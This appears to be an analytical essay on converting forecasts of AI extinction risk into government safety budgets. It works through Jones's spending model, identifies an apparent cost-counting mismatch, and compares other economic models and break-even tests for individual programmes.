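If the official is certain that dangerous AI will arrive within the period, Jones's model needs the risk conditional on that arrival. Otherwise, the official should multiply the conditional risk by the probability that dangerous AI arrives within the period. A forecast that already includes this probability should not be multiplied again. The superforecasters' 0.009% for 2036 already allows for their doubt that AGI will exist by then, so multiplying it by a probability of AGI would count that doubt twice.

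### Safety work that forecasters already expect

A forecaster who gives a 5% risk is taking into account the safety work they expect people to do. The model's baseline is the risk if people do no safety work, so it must be higher than the forecast unless the forecaster thinks that work is useless or harmful.

Tournament participants relied on future precautions when they argued for low forecasts. In the arguments Hadshar collected, teams wrote that the field of AI safety would keep growing, that governments would regulate AI if it became a risk, and that nobody would give AI control of critical systems because people would see the danger. These arguments may justify a low forecast, but they are poor reasons for a small budget, because part of the budget pays for the precautions. Spending nothing would remove one of the reasons the forecast was low.

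The 2020 survey of safety researchers described in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) measured the difference directly. For a world with less safety work, the median risk estimate rose from 10% to 25% and the mean from 23% to 32%. The question removed only further work by people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, three overlapping movements behind much of the early work on AI risk, although Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes it as removing all directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. AI companies and governments could continue their safety work, so the answers imply that the risk with no safety work at all should be higher than 25%. But many respondents probably belonged to these movements and were estimating the value of their own work, so they may have overstated the difference.

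If the expected safety work removes a fraction m of the baseline risk, then:

forecast = δ0 × (1 − m), so δ0 = forecast ÷ (1 − m)

The medians imply that m is 60%, because 10% is 40% of 25%. The means imply that m is about 28%. A forecast of 5% therefore corresponds to a baseline of 12.5% using the medians, or about 7% using the means.

This correction applies to someone setting the whole budget from zero. An official deciding whether to add one programme to work that others will do anyway should use the uncorrected forecast, because it gives the risk that the programme would address.

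For the machine-learning researchers, the conversion to Jones's input starts with the extinction part of the survey's 5%, which is 1.25 percentage points. Dividing by 0.4 to remove the effect of expected safety work gives 3.1%, and assuming a constant hazard turns that into about 0.43% for ten years. With the smaller correction for safety work, the ten-year figure is 0.24%. Jones's starting value of 1% is more than twice as high as either result, although it is lower than the survey's 5%. If all of the danger came within the decade, the input would be between 1.7% and 3.1%, and 1% would be cautious.

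## How a probability becomes a spending figure

The converted survey answers run from about 0.01% to about 3%. The official can use Jones's model to turn any of them into a share of GDP by solving one equation with a pocket calculator. Solving it by hand also reveals a problem in how the model counts costs. Correcting this problem reduces the budget at Jones's starting values from 15.8% of GDP a year to zero.

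### The planner's choice

Jones imagines a planner who decides for a country of identical people. The first period lasts T years, ten in the main case. Each person has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or does not. The probability that it does is δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If people survive, they live out the rest of their lives, worth V, and face no further danger from AI. The planner picks the x that gives the highest value of:

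u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

Here u(c) is the wellbeing people get from consuming c, and β reduces the weight of later wellbeing by 1% a year. Jones chooses a form of u in which the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/c². Someone whose consumption halves therefore values an extra dollar four times as much.

At the best x, the last dollar spent on safety does exactly as much good as the last dollar consumed. Economists call this the first-order condition:

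u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

The left side is the wellbeing a person loses by giving up one more dollar. The right side is how much that dollar reduces the probability of extinction, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. If the right side is larger, the planner should spend more.

Jones takes AI's arrival as given, so the planner cannot slow it down. The economist Danial Lashkari questions this assumption in the slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2023; the date must be an error, since Jones's paper is from 2025). Most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how fast companies develop AI, so a real safety budget also delays AI's benefits, and x does not include that loss.

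### The risk function and its starting values

Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk along this curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · exp(−αNx)

The first term is the part of the baseline risk that spending cannot remove. The second is the mitigable part, which shrinks towards zero as spending grows. N is the number of people, each spending x. Jones sets both N and income to 1, so x becomes s, the share of output that goes to safety.

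The remaining constant, α, comes from the effectiveness of spending, ξ, which is the fraction of the mitigable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. A year's GDP is a tenth of what the country produces in ten years, so α satisfies exp(−α/10) = 1 − ξ. When ξ is 0.5, α is 10 ln 2, or 6.93.

| Quantity | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Baseline risk, δ0 | 1% |
| Mitigable share, φ | 0.5 |
| Effectiveness of spending, ξ | 0.5 |
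| Length of the period, T | 10 years |
| Value of a remaining life today | 180 years of consumption |
| The same life after ageing and discounting | 122 years of consumption |
| Weight on future generations | 0 |

With these values, a country that spent a full year's GDP, or 10% of its output every year for ten years, would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending would bring it below 0.5%. Jones takes φ and ξ from the middle of ranges that cover nearly every possible value, so they aren't measurements and reflect how little is known about what safety work can achieve.

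The calculation starts from the usual value of a statistical life, $10 million. Average consumption per American was about $56,000 in 2023, so $10 million is roughly 180 years of consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger comes in ten years, which reduces the 180 years to 135. Discounting by 1% a year over those ten years reduces the figure to 122.

### Solving for the budget

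Putting these numbers into the first-order condition gives:

1 ÷ (1 − s)² = 6.93 × 0.5 × δ0 × exp(−6.93s) × 122

Collecting the constants gives a shorter equation:

exp(6.93s) = 423 · δ0 · (1 − s)²

The official can solve the equation by trial and error. At a baseline risk of 1%, a budget of 10% makes the left side 2.00 and the right side 3.43, so the country should spend more. At 20%, the left side is 4.00 and the right side is 2.71, so it is spending too much. The two sides meet at 15.8%, where both are about 3. They meet at 8.3% for a baseline risk of 0.5%, and at 23.2% for a baseline risk of 2%. All three answers match the ones Jones publishes.

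Spending 15.8% of GDP amounts to nearly $14,000 per American every year and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. By comparison, Lashkari puts all investment in AI at about 1% of American GDP.

The baseline risk, the mitigable share and the value of life appear in the equation only as a product, so halving any one of them has the same effect on the budget. Jones gets 8.3% both when the risk is halved to 0.5% and when the value of life is halved to $5 million. The budget would also be 8.3% if the risk stayed at 1% but spending could remove only a quarter of it instead of half.

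The 1/c² assumption matters less. Lashkari cites evidence that the value of an extra dollar falls much more slowly with wealth than 1/c² implies, with an exponent of about 0.3 to 0.8 instead of 2. An exponent of 0.5 raises the baseline budget from 15.8% to about 19%.

### The zero-spending threshold

When spending is zero, the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is 423 · δ0. If the right side is below 1, even the first dollar costs more than it is worth, so the best budget is zero. The zero-spending threshold for δ0 is therefore 1 ÷ 423, or about 0.24%.

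Under Jones's quicker rule, the optimal budget is zero if ξ × T × WTP is less than 1. WTP is the willingness to pay to remove all of the mitigable risk, about 0.6 of a year's GDP at the starting values. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the budget reaches zero when the risk falls to a third of its starting value, or 0.33%. This threshold is higher than 0.24% because the quicker rule uses ξ × T = 5 in place of 6.93. Jones's example of a risk too small to justify any spending is 0.1%, which is below both thresholds.

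The budget rises very fast just above the threshold. At a risk of 0.24%, it is practically zero. At 0.26% it is 1% of GDP, and at 0.3% it is 2.7%. No survey can distinguish a risk of 0.24% from one of 0.26%, so an official whose estimate falls in this range should not rely on the model to choose between no budget and a very large one.

### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

The values Jones publishes are enough to compare the total cost of the baseline budget with its total benefit, though Jones does not do so. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. With a life worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about 0.41 years of consumption. The model treats consumption without safety spending as equal to GDP, so the two figures are comparable, and the budget costs almost four times what it is worth. At $56,000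 a year, each person gives up about $88,000 for safety worth about $23,000.

Jones's willingness to pay leads to the same conclusion. Removing all of the mitigable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, or 6% a year for ten years. The model's budget is 15.8% a year, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk.

The mismatch seems to arise because an output of 1 means two different things. In the risk function, it means everything the country produces in ten years, so one year's GDP counts as one-tenth. In the value of life, it means one year's consumption, so a life is worth 180. The first-order condition therefore compares the consumption people lose in one year with the safety they buy over ten years.

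Counting every year's loss means replacing u(c) with 10 · u(c) in the planner's problem. The equation becomes:

exp(6.93s) = 42.3 · δ0 · (1 − s)²

This is the same as dividing δ0 by ten in the original. The zero-spending threshold rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%. At a baseline risk of 1%, the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety and later dollars buy less, so the best budget is zero. The best budget would match Jones's 15.8% if the baseline risk were 10%, and would be 8.3% if it were 5%. Discounting the later payments by 1% a year only lowers the threshold to about 2.3%.

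The result still does not hold if x is a "one-time investment", as Jones describes it in slides from August 2025. If people pay 15.8% of GDP in a single year and then stop, the model counts the cost correctly but exaggerates the effect. On Jones's definition of ξ, that payment would remove about a tenth of the mitigable risk, rather than the model's two-thirds, and the first dollar would again buy 42 cents' worth of safety.

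The mismatch also affects cases other than the baseline. Jones solves the model for periods of 5 and 20 years too, and the model reproduces both published answers only if people bear a single year's cost. The table compares the two ways of counting the cost for eight of Jones's twelve cases, each of which changes one starting value.

| Case | Jones's budget, share of GDP a year | First dollar's return, one year's cost | First dollar's return, every year's cost | Budget, every year's cost |
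|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 15.8% | $4.23 | $0.42 | 0 |
| Baseline risk 2% | 23.2% | $8.46 | $0.85 | 0 |
| Mitigable share 0.8 | 20.8% | $6.77 | $0.68 | 0 |
| Effectiveness 0.8 | 12.5% | $9.83 | $0.98 | 0 |
| VSL $15 million | 20.2% | $6.35 | $0.63 | 0 |
| Danger after 5 years | 16.9% | $2.60 | $0.52 | 0 |
| Danger after 20 years | 10.2% | $5.10 | $0.26 | 0 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | $15.50 | $1.55 | 4.9% |

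The other four cases use a lower risk, a lower value of life or less effective spending, so their budgets are also zero. The case with an effectiveness of 0.8 is so close to breaking even that discounting the later payments would give it a tiny budget.

The budget stays substantial only in the case that counts future people. That case adds one future generation as large as today's population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Jones's claim that even a purely selfish country should spend heavily therefore does not hold at the paper's own starting values. It would hold if the risk were higher, if spending were more effective, or with some combination of smaller changes. The same correction would lower the results of Jones's simulations, which use the same model.

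Jones does not appear to have corrected or defended the calculation. A January 2025 draft has the same equations and answers (15.8% and 8.3%), so the mismatch is not a late editing error. The University of Chicago Press published the paper as a book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), and the chapter's abstract still states that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. In the January 2026 interview with Gilson, Jones repeated that figure and the average of about 8% from the simulations. There seems to be no public code that would show how the program counts the years.

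The economists who commented on the paper did not raise the point either. Lashkari restates the first-order condition and the 16% without objection. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), Judith Chevalier writes that the paper's core message, that society should be investing significantly, "seems incontrovertible". Yet in her own calculation for asteroid defence, she compares the whole cost with ten years of reduced risk, and the AI calculation should be done the same way. Jones may have an answer that he has not yet given. Until he gives one, an official who uses the published equation should first divide the baseline risk by the number of years in the period.

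### What the first dollars achieve

The corrected threshold of 2.4% depends on the assumed effectiveness of safety spending. In two talks titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in February 2026 (Jones, 2026) and May 2026 (Jones, 2026), Jones said that spending a third of 1% of American GDP on safety, about $100 billion, is easy to justify. At the paper's starting values, $100 billion would lower a 1% risk by about 0.001 percentage points, or roughly one part in 900. Anyone who expects $100 billion to reduce the risk by more would use a higher ξ and get a lower threshold.

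Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion programme that would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's curve, the same money lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.011 points, roughly a ninth as much. Both figures are guesses, and they describe different events, but a ninefold difference in how much a given sum reduces the risk matters as much to the budget as a ninefold difference in the probability.

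The spending figure also depends on the shape of the curve. Jones bases the curve on the effect of spending an entire year's GDP, far more than any country has spent on safety, and assumes that each further dollar cuts the mitigable risk by the same proportion. Early spending could reduce risk much more than Jones assumes if researchers start with cheap and obvious precautions, or it could achieve nothing until a programme reaches some minimum size.

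Before introducing the curve, Jones makes a rough estimate by assuming that a 1% increase in safety spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Multiplying this ratio of 0.01 by a 1% risk and by 180 years of consumption gives a budget of about 1.8% of GDP. This estimate has the same accounting problem, and counting ten years of payments reduces it to about 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year for the United States.

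If that ratio stayed the same at every level of spending, the best budget would never be zero, because the first dollars would be extremely productive. The zero-spending threshold therefore depends on the exponential curve as well as the risk. A result of zero means that vast general spending isn't worth its cost under these assumptions, but a small programme with good evidence behind it could still be well worth its cost.

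### The comparison with COVID-19

Jones writes that the question of how much to spend on reducing AI risk at first seemed too open-ended for standard economics, but that the pandemic offered a useful comparison. COVID-19 killed about 1.3 million people in the United States, and Jones puts its mortality rate at around 0.3%. Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Jones argues that if many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, a comparable effort against it could be worthwhile.

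The comparison is easy to overstate, because the pandemic cost roughly 4% of one year's output, or 0.4% a year when spread over ten years. A country that spent 4% every year for ten years would spend ten times what the pandemic cost. At the same price per percentage point of risk, people would give up about 13% of one year's GDP to avoid a 1% risk from AI, or 1.3% a year for a decade.

The pandemic may also explain the accounting problem. Jones says the AI model is similar to one that Hall, Jones and Klenow built earlier for COVID-19, in which society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of 0.44%. If an emergency lasts about a year, one year's lost consumption is the whole cost. Extending the period to ten years but still counting only one year's cost would produce the mismatch in the AI model, though this is a guess about how it arose.

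The 4% is also a weak guide to what people should have paid. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think it was the right amount, and told Gilson that it shows only that large sums are easy to justify when many people could die. The comparison also leaves out how many deaths people prevented by giving up that output. The 0.3% describes how deadly the disease was, but a budget should depend on how much of the danger the money removes. In the 2026 talks, Jones calls the argument incomplete for this reason but says its intuition is correct.

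Chevalier also points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic reduced their own risk more than anyone else's, and that a government paying for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone, including countries that pay nothing, so its past willingness to protect its own people may overstate what it would pay for AI safety. She adds that neither the pandemic nor ordinary safety rules involved extinction. To use them as evidence, Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Voters might consider it much worse, or give it less weight because they find it hard to imagine.

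Lashkari notes that deaths from COVID-19 were easy to attribute and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what a country would be buying. He suggests climate change as another parallel, with more predictable trends and more concrete disasters, and estimates that the US spends about 0.6–1.2%, apparently of GDP, on preventing it. Climate spending is closer to an AI safety budget in one important respect, since it recurs every year and is meant to prevent harm that lies mostly in the future. Like the pandemic figure, it reflects what a country has been willing to pay, which may be far from what it should pay.

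## How the spending figure changes with the group that supplies the risk

The official can now enter each group's median into the formula and compare the budgets. The result depends on whether the official counts one year of payments, as Jones does, or all ten, and on how much of each estimate belongs in the next ten years. The first four rows of the table treat a group's whole estimate as a ten-year risk. The next four spread it evenly over the years to 2100. The last two also exclude disempowerment, which leaves only the quarter of the estimate that stands for extinction. Each budget is the share of GDP spent per year for ten years.

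| Group and reading of its answer | Risk entered | Budget, one year's cost | Budget, every year's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, as given | 0.38% | 5.3% | 0 |
| XPT AI experts, as given | 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| Machine-learning researchers (2023), as given | 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| Safety leaders, as given | 25% | 48.2% | 25.5% |
| XPT superforecasters, ten years | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| XPT AI experts, ten years | 0.41% | 6.1% | 0 |
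| Machine-learning researchers, ten years | 0.69% | 11.8% | 0 |
| Safety leaders, ten years | 3.8% | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Machine-learning researchers, ten years, extinction only | 0.17% | 0 | 0 |
| Safety leaders, ten years, extinction only | 0.87% | 14.3% | 0 |

In the United States, 2.7% of GDP is more than $800 billion a year and 25.5% is nearly $8 trillion. If the official takes the medians as given and counts every year's cost, the choice of group determines whether there is no programme or one that uses about a quarter of GDP.

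If the official converts the answers to extinction within ten years and counts every year's cost, all four groups' forecasts lead to a budget of zero. The choice of forecaster then matters only if the official adds another assumption, such as that the danger comes early. The safety leaders' own dates for advanced AI imply about a 3.1% risk of extinction before 2036, which supports a budget of 3.1% of GDP, or about 13% if the official also removes the effect of the safety work these leaders expect. Without the early dates, removing that effect raises their ten-year extinction risk from 0.87% to about 2.3%. This is so close to 2.4%, the threshold below which the optimal budget is zero, that the result depends on rounding and discounting.

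The official's choices within one group can matter as much as the choice between groups. With every year's cost counted, the machine-learning researchers' median risk of 5% gives a budget of 8.3% of GDP, while their mean answer to the same question, 16.2%, gives 21%. Their median answer to the loss-of-control wording, 10%, gives 15.8%. Choosing machine-learning researchers therefore narrows the budget only to between 8% and 21% of GDP, before any conversion.

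### Why the budget rises more slowly than the risk

Taking logarithms of the formula with every year's cost gives:

6.93s = ln(42.3 · δ0) + 2 ln(1 − s)

Doubling the risk adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the right side. Without the last term, s would rise by exactly 0.1, or ten percentage points of GDP. The last term, which reflects how much harder each further dollar is to give up, reduces the increase to about 7.5 points.

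The ten points come from the assumption that spending one year's GDP, or 10% a year for ten years, halves the mitigable risk. If the risk starts out twice as high, one more halving brings it down to the same level and costs another year's GDP. The planner stops when the remaining mitigable risk is too small to justify spending more. With every year's cost counted, this happens at about 1.2% for a starting risk of 3% and 2.1% for a starting risk of 25%.

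By Jones's calculations, the machine-learning researchers' 5% risk estimate is 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the budget based on it is only about six times as large. A fivefold increase in the risk, from 5% to 25%, multiplies the budget by 1.5. This looks reassuring, because large disagreements about the probability lead to smaller disagreements about spending.

The budget is much more sensitive to the choice of forecasters near the threshold below which the optimal budget is zero. When every year's cost is counted, going from the XPT experts' 3% to the machine-learning researchers' 5% triples the budget, although the risk rises by only two-thirds. The budget grows proportionally faster than the risk until the risk reaches about 6%, where the budget is about 11% of GDP. Three of the four groups' median forecasts are below 6%. Lowering the safety leaders' 25% estimate to 15% reduces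 the budget from 25.5% of GDP to about 20%, while raising an estimate from 2% to 4% increases the budget from zero to 5.8%.

### The other inputs

The table starts from a risk of 5%, where the budget is 8.3%, because nearly every budget would be zero at Jones's baseline risk of 1%. It changes one input at a time, using Jones's alternative values, and includes every year's cost.

| Input | Less favourable value | Budget | More favourable value | Budget |
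|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigable share, φ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 13.4% |
| Effectiveness of spending, ξ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 8.8% |
| Value of a statistical life | $5 million | 0.6% | $15 million | 12.7% |
| Time until the danger comes | 20 years | 1.5% | 5 years | 16.9% |
| Future generations counted | none | 8.3% | one | 20.2% |

The formula multiplies the mitigable share, the value of life and the probability, so how much each one affects the spending figure depends on how uncertain it is. Jones's alternative values for a life differ by a factor of three and those for the mitigable share by a factor of four, while the groups' median probabilities differ by a factor of 66. Wage studies and government guidance limit the plausible range for the value of a life. Nothing comparable limits the mitigable share, and Jones's simulations draw it uniformly from between 0 and 1. An official who thinks the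 share might be 2% or 100% faces a 50-fold range, which is close to the difference between the forecasters.

The budget responds differently to the effectiveness of safety spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 28% of the mitigable risk, the official should spend nothing, even at a baseline risk of 5%. As this share (ξ) increases beyond 28%, the budget rises to a little over 9% of GDP when ξ is around two-thirds, then falls because a very effective programme soon leaves little risk to remove. At a 5% baseline risk, optimism about safety work therefore hardly raises the budget, though pessimism can cut it to zero.

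An extreme enough assumption about how well spending reduces risk can also reverse the result that a group's forecast would otherwise give. With the safety leaders' 25% risk estimate, the optimal budget is still zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 6% of the mitigable risk. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, some spending is worthwhile if that share exceeds 98.7%. At 99%, the top of Jones's range, the superforecasters' estimate gives a budget of 0.14% of GDP, or a little over $40 billion a year for the United States.

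The table of budgets by source probably errs in giving every group the same φ and ξ. People often give a high risk estimate because they think nobody will find out how to control advanced AI, which implies a low mitigable share. If the safety leaders' 25% went with a φ of 0.05, the budget would be 0.6% of GDP. If the machine-learning researchers' 5% went with a φ of 0.8, the budget would be 13.4%, so the group with the lower risk estimate would support far more spending. None of the medians is paired with the same people's estimate of how much spending could reduce the risk. Asking for that estimate would probably improve the budget more than another survey of the probability alone.

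Jones's simulations vary several inputs at once. When the baseline risk is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 2%, the average budget is 8.1% of GDP, and 33.1% of runs give a budget of zero. Widening the range to 0–10%, which multiplies the average risk by five, raises the average budget to 20.7% and reduces the share of runs that give zero to 12.8%. Counting one future generation, with the risk still at 0–2%, raises the average budget to 18.4%. These averages include only one year's cost. The ranges also leave out much of the disagreement, since 0–2% excludes the XPT experts' 3% and 0–10% excludes the safety leaders' 25%.

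### A second model

Comparing Jones's model with a different one can show whether this pattern is specific to it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) starts at the moment when AI systems take over the main decisions in the economy. If the systems share human goals and continue to, consumption grows very fast forever; otherwise everyone dies, either at once or some decades later. A planner acting for all of humanity then decides what share of consumption people would give up, every year from then on, to be certain of the good outcome.

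For a single risk p of immediate extinction, their equations reduce to:

share given up = 1 − exp(−p · (ln C0 + g ÷ r))

C0 is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, g is the growth rate after the takeover, and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Growiec and Prettner's main example uses g = 30% a year and r = 3%. In this version of the model, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/c, so it falls more slowly as consumption c rises than under Jones's 1/c².

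The published results fit only if C0, which is not stated, is about 47,000. That looks like a person's yearly consumption in dollars, which would mean that someone could survive on $1 a year. The table therefore also includes a version with a minimum of $1,000 a year, and compares both versions with the budgets that Jones's formula gives when every year's cost is counted.

| Risk of extinction | Share given up every year, for ever | Same, with a $1,000 minimum | Jones's formula, ten years |
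|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 0 |
| 1% | 18.7% | 12.9% | 0 |
| 3% | 46% | 34% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 65% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 75% | 15.8% |
| 25% | 99.4% | 97% | 25.5% |

The 87.5% figure for a 10% risk comes from Growiec and Prettner, and the others follow from the same equation. They also claim that people would pay at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid risks of about 1%, but their calculation combines a 1% chance of immediate extinction with a further 1% chance after 50 years, for a total of nearly 2%. The payment is 25% in their main example and 12% at the lowest growth rate and highest discount rate they try. With a $1,000 minimum, the 12% falls to about 5%.

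The choice of group matters less here than in the corrected version of Jones's model, because even the lowest estimate supports a large payment. There is no risk level below which the planner spends nothing, since the payment buys complete safety. At high risks, the payment cannot exceed everything people have, so raising the risk from 10% to 25% adds only about 12 points. At low risks, the payment is nearly proportional to the probability, and going from 0.38% to 5% multiplies it by 8.5, more than the sixfold increase under Jones's original accounting.

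These payments are upper limits on a budget. An official could justify spending 18.7% of consumption on a 1% risk only if the money were certain to eliminate the risk, and no available spending is. Survival is also worth more in this model, about 690 years of today's consumption per person compared with Jones's 122, because the model includes humanity's whole future, discounted. When every year's cost is counted, using 690 in Jones's formula lowers the threshold from 2.4% to about 0.4%, just above the superforecasters' estimate.

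The source of the risk estimate matters even less in Growiec and Prettner's own treatment of the forecasters. Their model begins after an AI takeover, so it uses the risk given that a takeover has happened. To illustrate, they split several well-known estimates into the chance that advanced AI arrives, the chance that it takes over, and the chances that it has the wrong goals at the start or later. They assume a 2% chance of takeover to reach the superforecasters' 0.38%, and an 80% chance to reach a figure of 15% for Elon Musk. Both splits put the two wrong-goal risks at 10% each, so both imply giving up 93.9% of consumption.

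That result is correct for someone who already lives under AI control. If an official uses it to set a budget today, it leaves out the part of the superforecasters' view that made their estimate low. Growiec and Prettner also guessed the split, and they say that nobody should attribute it to the forecasters. The claim about paying 10% has the same problem. They link it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%, but they get a figure that low by assuming a 0.5% chance of a takeover. Using 0.01% directly gives a payment of about 0.2% of consumption.

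### When to build advanced AI at all

Growiec and Prettner also ask how large a risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept in exchange for the faster growth. For their preferred assumptions, in which the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/c^1.5, one passage gives the highest acceptable risk as 0.0028% and a later one gives 0.28%. Their results table gives the probability as 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and solving the equations again gives the same answer. The smaller figure is evidently a mistake, made by adding a percent sign without multiplying by 100. Readers can check this using the replication files that Growiec and Prettner have published.

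The slip would matter to an official who used the superforecasters' ten-year risk of 0.05%. The official would let development go ahead under a limit of 0.28% but stop it under a limit of 0.0028%.

For the medians as given, the exponent matters more than the choice of forecaster. With an exponent of 1, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% and so would allow advanced AI on any of the four groups' estimates. With an exponent of 1.5, the limit falls to 0.28%, and all four estimates exceed it. But that low limit depends heavily on the survival minimum. If people need $1,000 a year to survive instead of $1, the limit rises to about 9%, because they are much further from having all they could want and so gain more from growth. The planner would then reject advanced AI on the safety leaders' estimate of 25% but allow it on the other three. Whether the official needs to choose a forecaster therefore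 depends on the survival minimum, which the paper hardly discusses.

### Spending a fixed budget

Some decisions about safety resources may not depend on the forecaster. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research to make its AI more capable, and safety research. A regulator wants to increase the safety share and must decide whose computing power to cut. The regulator has already set a limit on the sacrifice. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received while the laboratory develops its most advanced system.

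The better source of computing power for safety work depends on the share customers will get once development ends. If that share will be above 63.5%, customers lose less by giving up computing power now than by waiting longer for capability research to finish. Below 63.5%, some should also come from capability research. Gan finds the same threshold whether the chance of catastrophe without extra safety work is 75% or 25%.

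The same plan, which takes computing power from customers and spends more of it early, lowers the 75% risk to 51% and the 25% risk to 14%. In both cases it removes nearly half of the accumulated danger, measured by the hazard rates behind those probabilities. Scaling every hazard by the same factor does not change how the plans rank, which is presumably why the dividing line stays where it is.

The regulator can therefore decide how to divide a given loss of services without first settling on a probability. The right size of that loss does depend on the probability, because the same loss lowers the risk by 24 percentage points in one case and 11 in the other.

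## Testing a single programme at today's level of spending

Few officials ever choose what share of GDP goes to AI safety. More often somebody brings them one proposal, such as a research institute or a round of grants, and they have to accept or reject it. They can do that without knowing the ideal budget, because the programme only has to be worth more than it costs:

reduction in the chance of extinction × population × VSL > cost

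A newsletter post from September 2026, Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, introduces this kind of reasoning through airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. At a VSL of $10 million, a $500 airbag is worth fitting if it lowers the owner's chance of dying by more than 1 in 20,000, and regulators can check that against crash records. (The post draws on two papers by Jones, and its writer discloses that Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic.)

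AI has no crash records, but the arithmetic is the same. The United States has about 340 million people, so at $10 million per life, certain extinction would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. Nobody could pay that, and the figure is only useful when multiplied by a very small change in probability. A programme that costs $1 billion breaks even if it prevents 100 American deaths on average, which is equivalent to lowering the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million.

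A programme that would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, however large that risk is, would be worth about $1.3 billion at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, $17 billion at the machine-learning researchers' 5%, and $85 billion at the safety leaders' 25%. If the official counts only the next ten years and spreads the superforecasters' risk evenly over time, the 0.38% falls to about 0.05% and the programme is worth about $175 million. If the programme costs $1 billion, it is worth funding under the first three valuations but not the last.

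The programme's value is proportional to the probability, so the 66-fold gap between the superforecasters' and the safety leaders' estimates produces a 66-fold gap in value. But the official only needs a yes or a no. If the programme passes at the lowest estimate or fails at the highest, the choice of forecaster doesn't change the decision.

Whether 0.38% or 0.05% is the right figure depends on the programme. Inspecting AI models during the next decade prevents deaths mainly in that decade, while a research result might still be in use, and preventing deaths, in 2070. But later deaths count for less. Shulman and Thornley report discount rates of 2% to 7% a year for American agencies. A death averted 50 years from now counts for more than a third as much as one averted today at 2%, but about a thirtieth as much at 7%.

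### Why a programme can pass when the best budget is zero

When every year's cost is counted, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero at any risk below about 2.4%, yet a programme can pass the break-even test at a risk of 0.38%. The model's zero also comes from a break-even test, but that test is applied to a dollar of average effectiveness, and Jones assumed how effective that dollar is.

On Jones's starting values, spending one year's GDP removes half of the mitigable risk. American GDP is about $29 trillion, so a $1 billion programme removes about 0.0024% of the mitigable risk. Only half of the total risk is mitigable, so the total falls by about 0.0012%, or one part in 83,000. At a risk of 0.38%, the programme prevents 15 or 16 American deaths on average and is worth about $155 million, far less than it costs. It would break even at a risk of about 2.4%, which is the model's threshold.

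If the forecast risk is 0.38%, a programme has to be about 6.5 times as effective as Jones's average dollar to pass. A programme that removes a ten-thousandth of the risk for $1 billion passes, because it is about eight times as effective. The threshold rises to 48 times at a forecast of 0.05% and falls to half at 5%.

### A package of measures against three dangers

Shulman and Thornley ran this kind of test on a list of measures the American government could adopt. The list covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They project that the whole list would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

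The estimate of the danger starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's probabilities for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Ord's 10% is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 multiplied by a 20% chance that it ends in an existential catastrophe. Together the three dangers give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% per decade if every decade is equally dangerous.

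Shulman and Thornley then claim that the package would lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would prevent 181,500 American deaths on average. They value each prevented death at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, which gives $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces that to $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per prevented death and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

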